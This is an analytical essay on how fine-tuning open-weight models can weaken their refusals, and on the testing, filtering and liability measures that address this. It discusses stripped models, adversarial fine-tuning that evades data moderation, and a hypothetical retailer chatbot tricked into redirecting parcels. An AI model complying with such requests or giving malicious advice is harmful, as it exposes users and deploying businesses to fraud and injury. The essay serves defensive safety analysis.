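A pathogen can spread from person to person on its own, while a model with weakened refusals usually does no harm until someone makes a harmful request. This makes a damaged model less dangerous than an escaped virus, above all in the worst cases, such as the influenza epidemic of 1977. The gap is narrower for everyday accidents, because few laboratory exposures reach the public. In their report on Canadian exposures in 2024, Tran and colleagues say that incidents rarely extend beyond the facility. Some AI failures also need no malicious user. A model with emergent misalignment can answer an innocent question with malicious advice, and a model that acts on its own can do damage while pursuing an ordinary task.

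Licensing makes the comparison less favourable to AI. Canada licenses and monitors more than 1,000 facilities, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can fine-tune a model without telling anybody. Careless changes to models are therefore easier to make and harder to count. But governments license laboratories because pathogens are dangerous, and a small model that writes product descriptions may contain little information that could hurt anyone.

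The typical developer is more like the staff of an unregistered US laboratory who do not yet know that a patient's sample contains a select agent. A developer who trains a model on harmless instructions may not know that it has stopped refusing harmful requests.

People often notice a laboratory infection. In 2009 a US researcher died of plague caught in a laboratory, and 92 colleagues and other contacts received preventive drugs, according to Tran and colleagues' study of exposed workers. Nothing comparable alerts a developer when a model stops refusing harmful requests. The clinical assistant in *SafeTune* scored 50.6% on medical exam questions after training, down from 52.5%, so a developer who tested only its medical knowledge would have seen little to worry about. This makes the risk greater, because the weakness can last as long as the model stays in use.

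This difference depends partly on habit. Laboratory workers also miss many exposures, and developers who tested a model before and after modifying it would notice a lost refusal. Repair can also be quick. One method moved the clinical assistant's refusal rate back towards the original in under five seconds.

Copying is the difference that most increases the risk from AI models. A laboratory can destroy a contaminated culture, but anyone can copy a released model any number of times. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces 146 derivatives of one IBM base model over five generations. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have been modified at least twice. A weakness introduced by the first modification can therefore reach people who have never heard of the developer responsible, and later training may reduce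 it or make it worse.

The original developer cannot recall downloaded copies of a model, as Microsoft found with WizardLM-2. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the larger example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people download more than 3 million times a month. Repaired models spread just as easily as damaged ones, but nobody has to switch to them.

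### Estimating the expected harm

These differences affect separate parts of the risk, which a simple formula can combine:

expected harm per year = N × w × h × L

N is the number of modified models, and w is the chance that the modification weakened refusals. h is the chance that a weakened model grants at least one harmful request during the year that the original would have refused. L is the average extra loss when this happens, compared with a refusal.

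As an example, let N be 3,353, the number of public derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B that Han and Takahashi found. This count leaves out private models, and it includes derivatives that nobody uses and others whose makers removed refusals on purpose. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, but that count would be much less useful because it includes original models, compressed copies and models that never had refusals to lose.

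Cao and colleagues trained this model with LoRA 15 times. All nine runs on general instructions weakened its refusals, and none of the six on mathematics or medical questions did. At those rates, if a fifth of developers train on general instructions, then w, the share of developers whose training weakens refusals, is 0.2.

The least damaged of those nine versions complied with 34.0% of harmful requests, about 33 percentage points more than the original. Suppose each harmful request has an independent 33% chance of getting help that the original would have refused. The chance that n requests produce at least one such answer is

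1 − (1 − 0.33)ⁿ

which is 33% for one request and 98% for ten. A chatbot that receives even ten harmful requests a year will almost certainly grant one. Nobody knows how many modified models receive that many. If 5% of them do and the rest receive none, h is 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049.

*ShareChat* (2025) provides the closest evidence on requests. It found toxic content from users in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations across five chatbots. This is a poor guide to h because toxic content includes insults, which aren't requests for help with a crime, and because people talk to a well-known chatbot differently than they talk to a model that sorts invoices.

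Finally, let L be $10,000, which is a pure guess. The estimate is then:

- 3,353 × 0.2 × 0.049 = about 33 models a year
- 33 × $10,000 = about $330,000 a year

| Term | Value | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| N, modified models | 3,353 | Public derivatives of this model, but not private ones |
| w, chance of weakened refusal | 0.2 | The effect of each dataset, but not how many developers use similar data |
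| h, chance of a harmful request being met | 0.049 | The rise in compliance, but not the number of harmful requests |
| L, average extra loss | $10,000 | Nothing |

The loss, L, is the most important unknown because it has no fixed upper limit, whereas w and h are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. Raising w to 1 would multiply the result by 5, and raising h to 1 would multiply it by about 20.

Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 losses are $10,000 and the other is $1 billion. The average becomes

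0.999 × $10,000 + 0.001 × $1,000,000,000 = $1,009,990

and the expected harm rises to about $33 million a year. At 33 cases a year, the billion-dollar loss would occur about once in 30 years. Like a short laboratory register, several years of incident reports would probably miss the event responsible for 99% of the expected harm.

A model with 8 billion parameters may be unable to contribute to a loss on that scale. If so, L is limited, and the number of harmful requests may become the main uncertainty. This limit may not apply to more capable models.

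Multiplying averages also hides large differences between models. One weakened model with a million users can do more harm than a thousand that nobody runs. The formula overstates the harm if developers test popular models more carefully, and may understate it if they don't.

### Attackers who can strip a model themselves

L counts only extra losses, so it depends on what an attacker would have done without the weakened model. A person determined to get harmful help can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, or download one that somebody else has already modified this way. If they would have succeeded without the careless developer's model, L is close to zero for that attacker, and the product is small whatever the values of N, w and h.

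The evidence that attackers have this option is strong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, conclude that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. They add that motivated people can still obtain copies after a hosting platform takes a model down. In 2026 an international team tampered with all 21 leading open-weight models it tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make the work harder.

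Ready-made versions are also plentiful. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers. Merged models and training datasets brought the total to 12,360 repositories. Until November 2025, producers published about 89 new originals a month. Then an automated tool made the work much easier, and the monthly figure rose to about 338.

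Earlier counts were lower. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found 8,608 repositories with 43.1 million downloads by September 2025, although its search terms included "roleplay", which does not necessarily mean that a model lacks safeguards. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* counted about 7,000 from a simple search of the site. The count by 10a Labs is also approximate, because a language model classified the repositories and no human checked its labels. The stripped models make up less than half of one per cent of the repositories on Hugging Face, but an attacker needs only one, so uncertainty about their number does not help the case against careless modification.

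A model deliberately stripped of its safeguards is also more useful to an attacker than one weakened by carelessness. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models, which complied with an average of 74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8% for five unmodified ones. Makers of stripped models often advertise the missing safeguards in the model's name. A carelessly weakened model may still refuse many requests, and an attacker would first have to discover that it was weak.

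Tse and colleagues apply similar reasoning to new open-weight models, arguing that a release adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. The objection succeeds for a determined attacker who wants only a chat model's advice.

### People who would not look for a stripped model

Many people who misuse a chatbot are less determined. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that taking a model off a hosting platform significantly hinders many casual malicious users. If a missing download page can stop someone, a refusal from the chatbot they are already using may stop them too. For example, someone who asks a shop's chatbot to write a threatening message may give up when it declines.

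This group may be shrinking as stripped models become easier to use. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend stripped models, and 37% were general-purpose chatbots. It classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, so a missing safeguard does not prove that the developer meant harm.

The objection barely applies when the person at risk is a vulnerable user. A patient in distress may ask a clinical assistant for something dangerous that the original model would have declined to provide. The patient was not trying to get round a safeguard and would probably never have looked for a model without one, so almost none of the resulting harm would have happened without the modification. But the evidence is thin. *SafeTune* tests illicit requests, which are a poor guide to how the assistant would respond to a patient in crisis.

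Companies that rely on inherited refusals can also be harmed themselves. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers who build open-weight models into their systems inherit those models' flaws. If a company's chatbot helps with a crime, the company may face complaints, lawsuits and lost customers, even if the criminal could have got the same help elsewhere. The availability of stripped models reduces the extra harm the chatbot does to the victim, but not the harm to the company.

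### When a careless change helps an attacker

A company's model may also have access that a stripped model lacks. For example, a retailer might fine-tune a model on past customer conversations to make it friendlier, then connect it to the order system. The original model would have refused to change a delivery address for someone who admitted the account wasn't theirs. The new version might agree, because it has learnt to start by helping, and still pass the retailer's tests of tone and accuracy. Months later, a fraudster could discover the weakness and use it to redirect other people's parcels.

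A stripped model on the fraudster's own computer would have been useless, because it could not reach the orders. The retailer's careless change created a hidden weakness, and the fraudster deliberately exploited it, causing a loss. In a case like this, even a determined attacker benefits from the developer's carelessness.

Looking for such weaknesses may take little effort. If 20% of companies' assistants have weakened refusals and a fraudster tries ten unrelated ones, the chance of finding at least one is

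1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

The fraudster can find a weak assistant without knowing in advance which developers were careless. They can then return to it or tell others, so more harmful requests go to the models least able to refuse them.

The ten assistants may not be independent, however. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few base models support many applications, an unresolved flaw can cause failures in all of them. If ten companies had tuned the same model on the same public dataset, the fraudster might find nearly all of the assistants weakened or nearly none.

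The retailer could have required a password for every change of address, which would have stopped the fraud even if the model had agreed to help. The loss depends on the model's access and on other safeguards, as well as on how far its refusals have weakened.

### A separate place in risk assessment

An assessor could describe the retailer's case as either misuse or malfunction. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally, and a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. The retailer's model malfunctioned from the day it was trained, and someone used it maliciously months later.

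Careless modification justifies a separate entry only if it calls for at least some different measures from misuse. If the same measures worked equally well against both, an assessor could leave them under one heading, however frequent accidents were. The retailer's case supports the separation, because monitoring for malicious customers could have detected nothing until the fraudster appeared, while a test of the model's refusals could have found the weakness before release. But a separate entry need not rank as high as misuse. Laboratory accidents may outnumber thefts, but that does not show that careless changes to AI models cause more harm than deliberate misuse.

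The assessor also has to choose a baseline. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk that a release adds to what existing models and technologies pose. One more weakened chatbot adds little risk compared with the thousands of stripped models already available, but it may add a great deal for the people who use it compared with the same product with its refusals intact. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, even when each looks acceptable.

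## Controls for negligence and controls for intent

Checks against malicious people cover who is modifying a model, what data they upload and what they do with the result. An honest retailer whose modified chatbot no longer refuses harmful requests would pass nearly all of these checks. Controls against negligence cover the modification work itself, and a few controls work regardless of intent. The table sorts the main controls by the kind of actor they stop.

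| Works mainly against | In laboratories | For AI models | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | FBI records check | Identity check on customers | Keeps out people with a known reason for suspicion |
| Intent | Locked freezers and inventories | Bans on harmful training data, monitoring of use | Blocks or reveals an act of misuse |
| Negligence | Safety training | Warnings in model documentation | Tells people about a danger they may not expect |
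| Negligence | Official review of changes to registered work | A second person's approval before deployment | Puts a change in front of someone who did not make it |
| Negligence | Checking that bacteria are dead before posting them | Re-testing refusals after fine-tuning | Reveals a fault that nobody can see |
| Negligence | Reports of spills and near misses | Reports of models that failed a re-test | Lets other people look for the same fault |
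| Both | Treatment of all liquid waste | Filters outside the model | Stops harmful material whoever let it through |
| Both | Using a weakened strain | Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Leaves less to release or misuse |
| Both | Restricted doors | Limits on what a model can reach | Limits the damage from any failure |

The categories overlap. Laboratories keep inventories partly to deter theft, for example, but in 2024 the inventories of US laboratories mostly exposed bad record-keeping.

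### Screening people, data and use

Anyone who wants to handle a select agent in the United States must pass an FBI check of official records and renew the approval every three years. The check barred between 10 and 30 people a year from 2015 to 2023, and 18 in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. But it finds only what is already on record, such as a conviction. Of the grounds for exclusion in 2024, only drug use is obviously relevant to how carefully a person works. Registered organisations screen their staff this way, and they still reported 83 releases that year.

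Companies that sell access to AI models can check their customers' identities, which is the first measure on Chin's list for intentional risks. Identity checks deter fraudsters who need to stay anonymous and make bans harder to evade, but they do not help a provider predict whether a retailer's training run will damage the model. With open-weight models, there may be no provider to check identities.

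Bans on harmful training data stop an attacker who uploads openly violent or hateful examples, but more careful attackers can get round them. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tested eight attacks that basic moderation of the training data could not detect. The researchers built an automated auditor that examines the data and the model before and after fine-tuning, then gives the job a risk score before anyone deploys the model.

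An auditor like this has access to the finished model, so it could also catch careless changes, depending on what it counts as a risk. The researchers tested it on the eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs. An auditor that cleared all five harmless jobs would look accurate even if one of them had weakened the model's refusals.

Monitoring begins once people use the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide, the company may restrict or block users whose activity in biology or chemistry looks suspicious. It may also take the milder step of holding back an answer while it runs further checks.

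An honest developer who fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca would pass all these checks. The developer has a real company and a legitimate purpose, the data contain nothing a screen would reject, and the training involves no suspicious requests. The results would be correct about the developer and the data, but the finished model would still comply with many harmful requests that the original model refuses.

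### Warnings, checklists and safe defaults

Controls against negligence work best when they match the type of error. Training and warnings help with mistakes, where a developer does not know that harmless data can weaken refusals. A checklist helps with lapses, such as forgetting to switch an output filter back on. Neither does much about slips, because a person who selects the wrong file believes it is the right one. Release software can prevent that slip by blocking any model without a matching test result. The same block deters violations, since an engineer in a hurry would have to bypass the software rather than just skip a step.

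A warning is most useful if it includes a number and an instruction. In the documentation for Llama-3.1-8B, Meta could state that LoRA training on general instructions has raised harmful compliance from 0.7% to at least 34%, and that developers should re-test the model before release. This would take Meta almost no effort, but it would reach only the developers who read the documentation.

Safe defaults protect developers who don't know that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Unless the user chose otherwise, a fine-tuning tool could use gentle settings, finish each run with some examples of refusals, and then test the model.

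By default, OpenAI saves a copy of a customer's model after each pass through the training data and keeps the last three, so that customers can return to an earlier one if later training makes the model worse at its task. These copies may not restore lost refusals, because refusals can weaken early in training. The original model is a more reliable backup for this purpose.

### Re-testing after every change

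A re-test measures the safeguard directly by comparing how often the model complies with harmful requests before and after the change. Every retrained version needs its own test, because chance alone can alter the result of retraining.

The test needs little computation. Cao and colleagues limited each answer to 128 tokens, so testing both models on 288 requests produces at most

2 × 288 × 128 = 73,728 tokens

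or roughly 55,000 words, about the length of a short novel.

A much smaller test can detect a collapse. Suppose a developer sends the modified model 20 harmful requests and fails it if it complies with two or more. If each request has the same independent chance p of getting help, the probability that the model fails is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰ − 20p(1 − p)¹⁹

- p = 0.7% (the original Llama model): 0.9%
- p = 10%: 61%
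- p = 34% (the least damaged Llama model after LoRA training on instructions): 99.7%

Twenty requests are therefore enough to catch the worst damage, with few false alarms, but they would miss a moderate loss of refusals about four times in ten. A developer who needs to detect moderate damage should use a few hundred. Real requests also differ in difficulty, so a small set should cover several kinds of harm.

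*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides free code that can run most of the comparison, testing an open-weight model before and after its safeguards are removed. It measures the model's willingness to answer dangerous requests, its knowledge of dangerous subjects and the quality of its ordinary answers. The toolkit treats intentional removal by a malicious actor and accidental removal by a benign one as separate threats, with different training data for each. Its 1,111 harmful questions cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, so a company would need to add requests about fraud and threats.

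The toolkit could be even more useful to the companies that publish models. Before release, a developer could fine-tune its own model on ordinary data and report how far refusals weakened, so that thousands of customers wouldn't each have to discover this themselves. Dombrowski and colleagues argue that safeguards should withstand foreseeable accidents as well as attacks. They reviewed the public documents of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek and found no sign that any of them had thoroughly tested its models with the safeguards removed.

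### Approval by a second person

US laboratories need federal approval to change their registered work with a select agent. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 changes to laboratories' registrations. Of these, 677 (71%) added or modified the stated purpose of the work. Experiments that could make a pathogen or toxin much more dangerous, such as giving a select agent resistance to a drug, need specific approval in advance. The programme received two such requests in 2024 and approved both.

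These rules apply to the change, not to the character of the person proposing it. An AI company could apply the same principle by reviewing full fine-tuning and training on general instructions more closely than training for a narrow task. Some software already separates permission to train a model from permission to deploy it. According to a mirrored copy of Microsoft's *fine tuning* guide, an ordinary user may train a model, but only an owner may deploy it.

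Requiring a second person to approve a modified model helps only if that person has different information or asks a different question. An approver who sees only that the new model answers customers well will approve it for the same reason its maker did. The approver therefore needs to see the new model's refusal test results alongside the original model's.

### Reporting near misses

In AI development, a near miss would be a model that failed its re-test and never reached a customer. If companies reported these failures, other developers could learn which models, datasets and settings tend to cause damage. But a company that discovers a bad combination has little reason to tell anyone.

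Laboratories learn from harmless incidents because many must report them. Of the 273 releases that US laboratories reported in 2024, officials agreed that 42 had posed little or no risk of exposing anyone. The government also runs confidential hotlines where the public can raise concerns about select agents, but these have received at most five reports a year since 2015. The contrast suggests, but does not prove, that a routine duty to report produces much more information than an invitation to come forward, because the two systems have different purposes.

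Fear of blame is one reason people don't report errors. A reporting scheme can reduce that fear by accepting anonymous reports, publishing the cause of an error without naming the company, and promising not to punish honest mistakes. That promise need not cover someone who knowingly broke a rule.

The best evidence that sharing information about failures works for AI is Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, which began only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

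### Evidence from laboratories

Laboratories have used most of these measures for decades, but there is little direct evidence that they reduce accidents. Garbuglia and colleagues attribute many accidents to poor training or inexperience. They cite a survey in which about 43% of students correctly answered questions on laboratory ventilation, compared with 69% of laboratory workers. Only 12.7% of young researchers were familiar with emergency safety equipment or knew how to use it. Training could close such gaps, but the survey does not show that this would prevent infections. Inexperience also did not explain the confirmed infections in Canada.

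The US record looks more encouraging. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory worker since the programme began in 2003, and has caused no reported illness among the general public. But registration brings staff screening, training, inspections and physical barriers together, so nobody can tell from this record which of them prevented harm. There is also no comparison group of similar laboratories without the rules.

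ISO 35001, an international standard for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, might eventually allow a better test. It covers risk assessment, staff training, incident reporting and continual improvement. Garbuglia and colleagues recommend it but note that few laboratories use it and that many can obtain a licence without it.

Reporting schemes are especially hard to evaluate because a successful one raises the number of recorded accidents. A laboratory that records every spill will look more dangerous than one that hides them. Researchers would need an independent measure, such as infections found by routine blood tests, to know whether safety had improved.

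Nobody has measured whether warnings or checklists change what AI developers do. The case for re-testing is stronger because it rests on direct experimental evidence that tests can detect weakened refusals, rather than on a laboratory analogy. That evidence does not show whether developers then repair the model.

### Barriers that do not depend on care

A filter outside the model checks requests, answers or both, and its weights do not change when a developer fine-tunes the model. Suppose a damaged model complies with 34% of harmful requests and a filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers. Harmful answers would then get through for 3.4% of harmful requests (0.34 × 0.1). The real figure could be higher if the filter and the model tend to fail on the same requests.

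A filter works against both careless and malicious actors only when they do not control it. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can trivially disable an external filter. An honest company does not want to disable the filter, but it may never install one, because the filter is separate software that is not included with the model's weights.

Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data is harder to undo. A model that never learned how to grow a pathogen cannot explain it well, even if it no longer refuses any request. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing material on whole areas of science appears to have a lasting effect, while filtering for toxicity or for refusal of harmful requests does not. One filtering method took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents. Another team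 found that its version of filtering did not work on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data does little for most small companies. Nobody can remove the knowledge needed to write a threatening letter without removing ordinary English. Filtering reduces the largest losses a weakened model could cause, but it doesn't make the model's refusals less likely to weaken. A company could restore the missing knowledge by accident, for instance by fine-tuning the model on its own files about hazardous biology.

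Access limits, such as requiring a password for every change of delivery address, reduce the damage whether or not the model refuses. They also work if a chatbot misunderstands an honest customer.

### Tamper resistance and the honest user

Some developers try to build safeguards that survive further training, a property called tamper resistance. These safeguards have performed poorly against attackers. One example is unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers have recently reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples.

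A control that fails against an attacker may still work when an honest developer modifies the model. The attacker picks data to restore the forbidden behaviour and tries different settings until the behaviour returns, while the developer picks data for another purpose and stops when the model performs the intended task.

Suppose a safeguard fails once training has moved the model 10 units in a certain direction. An attacker who moves it 0.5 units per step succeeds after 20 steps. A developer whose training moves the model almost entirely in other directions might move it 0.01 units per step in this one, so 200 steps would move it only 2 units and leave the safeguard intact. The example assumes that the drift does not speed up, but the geometric theory of Springer and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this.

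Tests with harmless data have had mixed results. *RefusalGuard* preserved most refusals during harmless training. Guo and colleagues trained extra refusals into Llama-3.1-8B, but most of these disappeared after training on 100 harmless examples. Dombrowski and colleagues cite research in which small differences in training settings removed safeguards that their makers described as tamper-resistant. An honest developer could choose such settings by chance.

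Anyone who publishes a tamper-resistant model should test whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning on ordinary customers' data as well as deliberate attacks. A safeguard that fails under every attack but survives the hundred most common kinds of harmless fine-tuning would still be very useful to ordinary businesses, even though it would do little to stop terrorists.

### What providers and model hubs check in late 2026

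OpenAI tells a customer which safety categories a fine-tuned model failed, but its guide does not mention comparing the model with the original. A model that had lost most of its refusals would presumably pass if it stayed just inside the limit in each category.

This protection is disappearing along with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Since 2 July 2026, OpenAI has refused new training jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and everyone else loses access in January. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals tool, which customers could use to run their own tests, to close on 30 November 2026. Customers can still test their models elsewhere, and OpenAI directs them to Promptfoo.

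According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company tests a finished model by simulating conversations with it. Customers cannot change the thresholds, so a developer in a hurry cannot loosen the test. They also do not pay for a training run whose model fails, which gives them one less reason to resent the test.

The test appears to have two gaps. First, it covers only violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, so a model that had started to explain how to commit tax fraud might pass. OpenAI's categories, by contrast, include advice on illicit acts. Second, Microsoft mentions only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 on its page, and doesn't promise to test open-weight models that customers train on the same platform. It plans to retire deployments of one fine-tunable version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2027.

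Model hubs provide a weaker check. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models stripped of their refusals, so it evidently does not require uploaded models to refuse harmful requests. A hub could still help honest developers without banning anything. It could ask every uploader whether they had tested the model's refusals, and display "not tested" if they left the answer blank.

### A customer-service model

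A small furniture shop might download Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fine-tune it with LoRA on 1,600 past customer conversations. If the training did as much damage as the mildest of the instruction runs on that model, harmful compliance would rise from 0.7% to 34%. The prices below are rough guesses.

- **Identity check and data screen:** Neither would find the fault, because the shop is honest and its data are clean.
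- **Warning in the documentation:** Reading it takes five minutes. It might prompt a test but cannot detect damage.
- **Test with 20 requests:** An employee can send the requests and read the answers in an hour or two, at a cost of about $100. The test would almost certainly find the fault.
- **Test with 288 requests:** This costs about $1,000 and shows how large the damage is.
- **Second person's approval:** Half an hour of a manager's time costs about $50 and helps if the manager insists on seeing a test.
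- **Output filter:** This would not reveal the fault but would block most of the harmful answers.
- **Password for changes to orders:** This takes perhaps a day of programming. It would prevent fraud through the order system, though not harmful advice.

A hosted test is another option. Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note* describes a service in which one GPT-4o model attacks a customer's application and another rates the risk of each answer, from very low to high. The service tests the whole application, including any filter and standing instructions, so an application with a damaged model might still score well if its filter is strong.

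If the chatbot receives ten harmful requests a year, the expected number of harmful answers is:

- with no controls: 10 × 0.34 = 3.4
- with a filter that blocks 90% of them: 0.34
- after a test and a repair that restores the original rate: 10 × 0.007 = 0.07
- with both: 0.007

The short test is the best place to start because it finds the fault before launch for about $100, although a repair might cost another $2,000 in staff time. The filter uses computation and annoys customers for as long as it runs. If the chatbot gives 100,000 harmless answers a year and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, 1,000 customers will get no reply. A shop may decide to do without the filter if it sells sofas, but may want to keep it if it sells kitchen knives or medicines.

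### Misleading tests, optional defaults and extra work

A re-test can give the wrong result. Automated judges make mistakes, and a developer who repeatedly adjusts a model until it passes may fix only the behaviour that the test covers. A good model can also fail. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that a model had failed the company's safety test even though an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had issued an update to prevent a recurrence.

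Testing the original model alongside the new one helps explain a jump in scores. If both scores jump, the test has probably changed, and if only the new model's score jumps, the fine-tuning is the likelier cause. Keeping some requests secret from the people who train the model makes it harder for them to tune it for the test. A person can also read a sample of the answers, which takes minutes when there are only 20. The test can still be wrong with these checks in place, but it gives developers evidence they would lack without it.

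Safe defaults help prevent negligence, even though they are easy to switch off and an attacker will do so immediately. An honest developer has to choose to switch one off, and so becomes aware of an effect that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. For example, a developer who disables the safety test knows that the model is untested. The greater danger is a default so annoying that everyone disables it, as might happen if a tool added so many refusals that a shop's chatbot declined to discuss knives.

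The most persuasive objection is that these controls burden honest people while attackers ignore them. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another thread on the same forum, a developer reported that OpenAI had rejected training data the developer considered clean, without clearly explaining why. Another participant complained that a dataset they had spent time and money on was blocked a month later. These complaints are unverified and come from people who had a reason to be angry, but every screening system wrongly rejects some acceptable data.

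The complaints are about data screens, which are a control against intent, and are a good reason to stop relying on those screens for a problem they cannot detect. Controls against negligence fall on honest developers because they are the ones who make careless changes. The burden is fair if it is small compared with the risk. A fixed cost of $1,000 matters more to a furniture shop than to a bank, so providers and tool-makers have a reason to build the test in and run it automatically.

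## Legal responsibility for careless changes

Suppose the furniture shop skips the test, and its chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice that Meta's original Llama model would have refused to give. The customer is hurt and wants compensation. The shop unintentionally weakened the model's refusals and also deployed it to the public. In other cases, one company modifies a model and another deploys it.

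Regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, imposes duties in advance and lets authorities fine companies that neglect them. Liability law determines who compensates a victim after harm occurs. As of December 2026, regulation barely applies to a modifier like the shop in either Europe or the United States, so its responsibility depends mostly on liability law.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

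The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and another for AI systems, the products that companies build with these models. Most duties concerning a model fall on its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, the Act does not settle who must comply when someone else fine-tunes the model.

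The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as the provider of the modified model if the change uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The Commission reasons that modifiers should take on new duties only if they significantly change what a model can do or the large-scale risks it poses, and that a training run of this size will probably cause such a change.

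A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed for training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

- original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- threshold: a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³
- fine-tuning on 1,600 examples of 300 tokens: 6 × 8 billion × 480,000 = 2.3 × 10¹⁶

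The fine-tuning run uses about 31 million times less computation than the original training, and about 10 million times less than the threshold. The 300-token length is an assumption, but no plausible length would change the result. To reach the threshold, the shop would need nearly 17 billion examples. Yet in experiments by Cao and colleagues, 1,600 Alpaca examples raised the model's harmful compliance from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%.

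If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original training took, the guidelines use a fixed figure instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that figure is a third of 10²³ operations, still more than a million times the computation used in the shop's run.

Computation is a reasonable proxy for new capabilities but a poor one for lost safeguards. Lowering the threshold would not solve this problem, because it would give thousands of small developers more paperwork without obliging any of them to re-test whether their models refuse harmful requests. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, ordinary providers must document their model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. Adversarial testing is compulsory only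 for models with "systemic risk", a class presumed under the Act to begin at 10²⁵ training operations, about 14 times the number used to train Llama-3.1-8B.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

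### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

The amended *Article 25*, published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lists three ways another company can become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name on the system, modify it substantially, or give an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system.

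Under the AI Act, a modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer whose software ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, and adds attendance records and video analysis, the change is likely to be substantial. It is less clear whether retraining the software on the past year's applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings, would be substantial. Either could alter the risk, although lowering the cut-off changes neither code nor training data.

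This test suits careless modification better than the one-third rule because it depends on a change's effect, so a small training run can count. Schnurr proposes that official guidance list fine-tuning on different data and changes to filters or guardrails among the changes that may affect compliance. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing that guidance.

The test has two weaknesses. Changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment do not count as substantial, so a provider can leave itself more room to retrain later by describing its plans broadly. And under the EU's general guide to product rules, a company that modifies a product need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. This is sensible for a machine with separate parts, but a developer who fine-tunes a model and wrongly believes that its refusals are unaffected would skip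 the test that could reveal the mistake.

Even a well-assessed change can cause problems in another system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses those scores to set how sensitive its alarms are. A planned update makes the scores more accurate, especially for elderly patients. But the alarm system was validated on the old scores and may now perform worse. The update is probably not a substantial modification, and nobody has modified the alarm system.

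The furniture shop escapes these rules entirely, because a chatbot that answers questions about sofas is not high-risk.

### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so it does not yet bind anyone.

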